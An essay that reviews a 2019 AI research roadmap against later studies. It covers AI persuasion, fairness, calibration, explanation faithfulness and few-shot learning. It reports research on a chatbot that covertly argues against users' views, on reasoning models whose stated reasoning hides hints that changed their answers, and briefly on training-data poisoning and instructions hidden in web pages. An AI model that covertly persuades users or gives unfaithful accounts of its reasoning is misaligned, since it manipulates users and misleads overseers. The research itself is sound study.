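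In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

But the effects faded. Hackenburg's group had found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that 36 to 42 percent of the change remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

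Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the participants' worry, an assistant with a hidden agenda. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

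These findings are compatible because the amount of exposure differed so much. Hackenburg's participants had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour on one policy, while the hidden persuader could act only when its user raised the subject, which most people probably rarely do. When Velez and colleagues arranged a full conversation, they also found a large effect. This also fits the argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that AI persuades people better than human experts do in studies, but that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside them.

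The small effect is reassuring about elections, but less so about the health coach. Its owner would talk to it about food every day, giving it constant chances to persuade, and a purchase needs only a moment's agreement rather than a lasting change of mind. An experiment on economic policy can't show how much the coach would influence what its owner buys.

It is also unclear how much the 10-year milestone of warning users would help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in two studies with 3,208 people that a short general warning made political persuasion less effective. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), where AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs, telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The AI became clearly less persuasive only when it was instructed to argue without evidence.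 Warnings may make people resist rhetoric more than facts, so they may offer less protection against false claims presented as facts.

### Fairness, work and who should study them

Gil and Selman wrote that companies had rushed AI to market before doing the safety engineering or considering its effects on society. They worried most about decisions in criminal justice, policing, credit, hiring and college admissions, where a biased system can deepen existing inequality. They wanted researchers to identify settings in which AI does more harm than good, and to consider ethics during design instead of studying the damage afterwards.

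The 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research advised deciding what to observe in an AI system and how to measure it, then supporting the measurements with laws, audits and enforcement. It also warned that a single measure can miss important harms. This had already happened with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

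Both can be true. Suppose a program assesses two groups of 100 people. In each group, it flags 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, 50 people will reoffend. The program flags 30 of them, but also 20 of the 50 who won't reoffend, or 40 percent. In the second group, only 25 will reoffend. The program flags 15 of them, but also 10 of the 75 who won't, or 13 percent. Better engineering alone can't remove this conflict while the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions remain imperfect, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

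Gil and Selman recommended studying which tasks within a job AI can take over and where people remain valuable. They also wanted to retrain technical workers as AI engineers, or as technicians who collect and label data. The retraining advice is partly outdated because developers now use AI for much of the coding and labelling that these workers would have done.

The Roadmap said ethics research belonged "naturally" in universities, which bring together computing, the social sciences and the humanities and have different incentives from companies. The persuasion studies partly support this. Velez and Kalla, both university political scientists, tested a hidden persuader that companies would not have been eager to publicize. Hackenburg and several colleagues work at Oxford, though the UK AI Security Institute supported their experiments.

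Universities are less able to study the newest models from the inside. A government institute found the misbehaviour in the nine test runs, and only Anthropic could search its own 481 million transcripts. Independence is still valuable, but it doesn't give researchers access. Jurkovic and colleagues belong to neither a company nor a university. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it approved publication without redactions.

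## How would an AI system know its limits, explain itself and learn from few examples?

A doctor who sees an unfamiliar rash can send the patient to a specialist, but a typical image classifier of 2019 that had learned 20 skin diseases would assign any rash to one of the 20, often with high confidence. Participants in the workshop on self-aware learning wanted every AI system to have a *competence model*, a description of the conditions under which its results are accurate. The model would cover gaps in the training data, differences between the training setting and the place of use, and possible errors in the learning method. By 2040, every system would build such a model and keep it up to date.

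### Threats to trust

The participants' first concern was whether a system's training examples represent the cases it will meet and whether people have measured and labelled them correctly. A system trained on data from patients at a university hospital may do badly at a veterans' hospital, where the patients are older and mostly men.

Developers can also frame the problem wrongly. For example, many methods treat each case as independent, so a system that judges every blood test separately can miss a slow decline across ten of them. An attacker who slips false examples into the training data of a face recognition system might later get through a locked door. The participants also worried that large neural networks are too complex for programmers or users to understand directly.

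The 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research proposed four responses. A developer could keep complete control of the system and its data, which would stop most attacks but wouldn't help when the world changes. Developers could build in a margin of safety, as engineers do with bridges. A system could detect and repair problems by checking new data against its assumptions and adapting when they fail. Finally, it could quantify the uncertainty of each prediction and explain itself by using models that people can read.

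Developers of today's assistants have mostly given up on complete control. Their models learn from web text and read web pages while they work, and anyone can hide instructions in those pages. The margin of safety is also harder to apply to AI than to bridges, because a bridge engineer can measure load in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for how far a new case lies from the training data.

### Confidence and accuracy

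*Calibration* is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose a hospital uses a system that states 90 percent confidence on each of 100 cases. If the system is well calibrated, it gets about 90 right. If it gets only 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and the hospital has 30 errors instead of the 10 it expected.

Leading models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In the question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with an average confidence of 98.5 percent, but only about 83 percent were right. The match was much closer for Anthropic's Fable 5. When it stated at least 90 percent confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5 percent and it was right 94.8 percent of the time. On a harder version of the test, with the evidence buried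 in other material, Fable 5's accuracy on such answers fell to 88.9 percent while its confidence hardly changed.

Some of the overconfidence may come from training. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Rewarding only correctness doesn't penalise misplaced confidence.

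Badly calibrated confidence estimates can still be useful. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it was at least 50 percent confident of settling. They dropped 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. For the other 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7 percent, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, so answering "50 percent" every time would have been a better forecast. The gap between expected and actual solutions probably overstates how overconfident the model is in general, because choosing problems by its own estimates favours those it overrates. Still, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician could use its estimates to decide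 where to start.

Besides rating single problems, a competence model should describe in advance which kinds of task a system does badly. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested this with models that answer questions about images. They showed each model two sample questions of one kind, such as counting objects or reading charts, and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would get right. On average, 26 open models predicted 84 percent and achieved 72 percent.

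The models did even worse at comparing tasks. When Kim and Moon compared two kinds of task, a model's predictions identified which was harder for it only 52 percent of the time, about the same as chance. The average accuracy of other models identified it 94 percent of the time. A user would therefore learn more about a model's weak points from other models' test results than by asking the model. A model can estimate its overall accuracy well and still misjudge which tasks are hard for it. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall score of 86 percent and achieved 87, but the task on which it predicted its lowest score, searching high-resolution images, was one of its best.

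Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of the same kind and averaged the probabilities it assigned to its own answers. These averages gave a slight indication of weaknesses that other models didn't share. Developers might be able to build a competence model from such signals, but the models' own predictions don't yet reflect them.

Reliability is a related problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with a first question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On a single try, the best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. When they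 had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 percent.

Much of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The lower figure is more useful for an unattended task, such as reading a meter every hour. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general.

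### When the world changes

More data can reduce some kinds of uncertainty but not others. After three tosses of an unfamiliar coin, you can't tell whether it is fair. A thousand tosses would nearly settle that, but you still couldn't predict the next one. A confidence figure of 50 percent doesn't show which kind of uncertainty a system faces. The participants wanted AI to distinguish the two, because a system that lacks data should ask for more, while one that faces real chance should report the odds.

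Both kinds of estimate become unreliable under *data shift*, when the training data no longer represent the cases a system handles. Only the mix of cases may change, as at the veterans' hospital, or the relationships in the data may change, as when a virus mutates and the old symptoms point to a different illness. In the extreme case, which the participants called the *open category* problem, a case belongs to a category that was never in the training data, such as a new disease.

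The roadmap was slightly too pessimistic in saying that there were "essentially no existing methods" for measuring uncertainty under data shift. In April 2019, the statistician Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues had published *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, which handles a change in the mix of cases. The method gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and uses past cases to make the set large enough to contain the right answer, say, 90 percent of the time. If old patients are twice as common at the new hospital, the method gives each old patient among the past cases twice the weight. The guarantee fails if the relationship between patients' characteristics and their diagnoses changes, and the method can't add a disease that nobody has listed.

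The 5-year milestone for uncertainty included methods that handle basic cases of data shift, which researchers have developed. It also included a good theoretical understanding of the different sources of error, which statisticians have for simple models but not for large language models.

The roadmap set a separate 5-year milestone for AI that identifies and corrects data shift in a narrow field, such as one type of medical diagnosis. This milestone is partly met. Software can warn a hospital when new scans stop resembling the training scans, but people usually have to find the cause and decide how to fix it. The participants hoped that better records would help. If a record shows that a new sensor rescales its readings, a system can convert them back and keep using what it has learned.

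Kim and Moon's results suggest that today's models would be poor at giving such warnings themselves. Every open model in their study underestimated how much its counting accuracy would drop as the number of objects grew. With blurred or partly covered images, most overestimated the drop.

### Are the explanations true?

In the roadmap, a model is *interpretable* if a person who inspects it can then predict how it will respond to an input. An *explanation* is anything, such as an argument or a picture, that lets a person do the same for a particular case. An explanation should also suit its audience. If a system explains that a company in Orlando is not in coal mining because Florida has no mining companies, that could satisfy an expert but puzzle a customer who doesn't know the rule. Participants in the workshop on meaningful interaction also wanted explanations because they thought people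 would discover a system's biases through them.

The 5-year milestone was to build accurate models that people can interpret, for data with meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. Developers met it early. Microsoft's explainable boosting machine, released in 2019, draws a curve showing how each feature raises or lowers a prediction. On tables of data, it is often about as accurate as methods that people can't interpret.

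Language models don't work on such tables, but they explain themselves fluently. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without help and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was right, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and Young checked whether the reasoning in those runs acknowledged the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. An earlier study had found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

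People who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts, but in only 28.6 percent of the answers. The rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

A model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to solve the problem, according to the review of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). On easier questions, a model may keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. A multiple-choice question with a hint needs few steps, so the stated reasoning in Young's test may be near its least faithful.

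Some evidence also suggests that larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own answer should change, then checked whether it did. The success rate was about 12 points higher with each doubling of model size. Young found that training method and model family mattered more than size, but that study tested whether models disclose a hint, which is a different task from finding an edit that changes the answer.

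*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's response to a changed input, which is very close to the roadmap's own definition. Kathleen McKeown, one of the leaders of the workshop on meaningful interaction, helped develop this kind of test in 2023. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short program in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had probably misled it.

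Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked another AI model to predict which edits would change the behaviour. The model did no better with any of three tools that read a network's internal activity than with the conversation alone. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, but on models trained to hide a secret, which tends to leave unusual traces. Ordinary mistakes don't seem to leave such clear traces. For example, the tools often showed both the variable names and the error, but not that one had caused the other.

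The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers. The models improved greatly, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted the changes just as well. The study therefore found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings.

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what a network computes internally, without relying on the model's account of itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has useful tools but serious gaps. Many behaviours remain unexplained, and tools that work in the laboratory can fail without warning on unfamiliar inputs. Detailed methods also need a lot of computation. One such method can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion connections, and the leading models are far larger.

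Even careful explanations can be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn a type of abstract algebra. Others offered a different account in 2024, and a third group showed in 2025 that both had missed part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues recommend combining interpretability with behavioural tests rather than treating it as proof of safety by itself.

The roadmap's 10-year milestone, due in about 2029, is for all high-risk uses to require interpretable or explainable models. The European Union's AI Act partly meets this by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. A stricter law would be hard to satisfy with a language model, because a fluent account of its reasoning meets the roadmap's definition only if it helps people predict what the model will do.

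### Learning from a few examples

Machine learning in 2019 usually needed thousands of labelled examples, which don't exist for a rare disease. The participants used birds to illustrate how a system could learn from fewer. A system that studies many species learns that the back, breast and beak are important for telling them apart. It knows the American robin by its black back, orange breast and short, light-orange beak. The first time it sees a wood thrush, it can record it as a similar bird with a reddish-brown back and beak and a white breast with black spots. One picture is enough because the system already knows which parts to compare. With a written description of those parts, it could recognise a thrush without having seen a picture of one, which researchers call *zero-shot* learning.

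In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a more general method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Their model, GPT-3, could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A user could write three customer reviews, label each one "happy" or "unhappy", and add a fourth without a label. GPT-3 would supply the missing label without further training. On a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3 percent right with only an instruction, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with many. Like GPT-2's abilities, this one came from learning to predict text, and nobody had to design a list of parts to compare.

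The 5-year milestone was only "better, more effective schemes" for learning from few or no examples, and GPT-3 met it within a year. A harder question was whether models could learn something truly unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-2, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026.

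ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored below 1 percent. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), but on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, which allows a fairer comparison, Astra scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

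*Transfer learning*, the use of knowledge from one task in another, has become the normal way to build AI. Developers train one large model and adapt it to many jobs. But the 5-year milestone also included a better ability to describe how tasks relate, and developers still usually find out whether a skill transfers by testing.

Lasting memory is further behind. A network trained on new material can lose older skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In the roadmap's example, a traffic system adapts to a closed road and then has to relearn the open road from scratch. Developers reduce the problem by mixing old material into the new training, or avoid it by using retrieval and saved notes, which leave the network unchanged.

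### Causes, physics and robots

A system can learn a true pattern and still give dangerous advice. Rich Caruana and colleagues described such a case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would rate asthma patients as low-risk, and a hospital that relied on the model might send them home. The researchers could see the error because the model was interpretable.

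A *causal model* would predict what happens if the hospital changes the treatment. The 5-year milestone of free software that learns causal models, with uses in at least two fields, has largely been met. Packages such as causal-learn and DoWhy are free, and researchers have applied causal methods in biology and medicine. The software still depends on assumptions that people supply, because records that omit intensive care can't show why the asthma patients survived.

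The participants also wanted to combine machine learning with known science and to beat the best physical models in several applications within 5 years. Weather forecasting is the clearest success. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European physical model on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. It learned from decades of weather records that physical models had helped to reconstruct. A year later, Google's NeuralGCM combined the two approaches more directly, using equations for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere and a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation.

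Robotics has moved more slowly. The roadmap's 5-year milestone was for people without technical training to be able to teach robots in everyday settings, both by instruction and by demonstration. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot following plain-language instructions to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. Google DeepMind reported the same year that one of its robot models could learn new tasks from 50 to 100 demonstrations. But such demonstrations usually come from trained operators who steer the robot by remote control. The milestone is only partly met, because teaching a robot something new at home is still much harder than telling it what to do.
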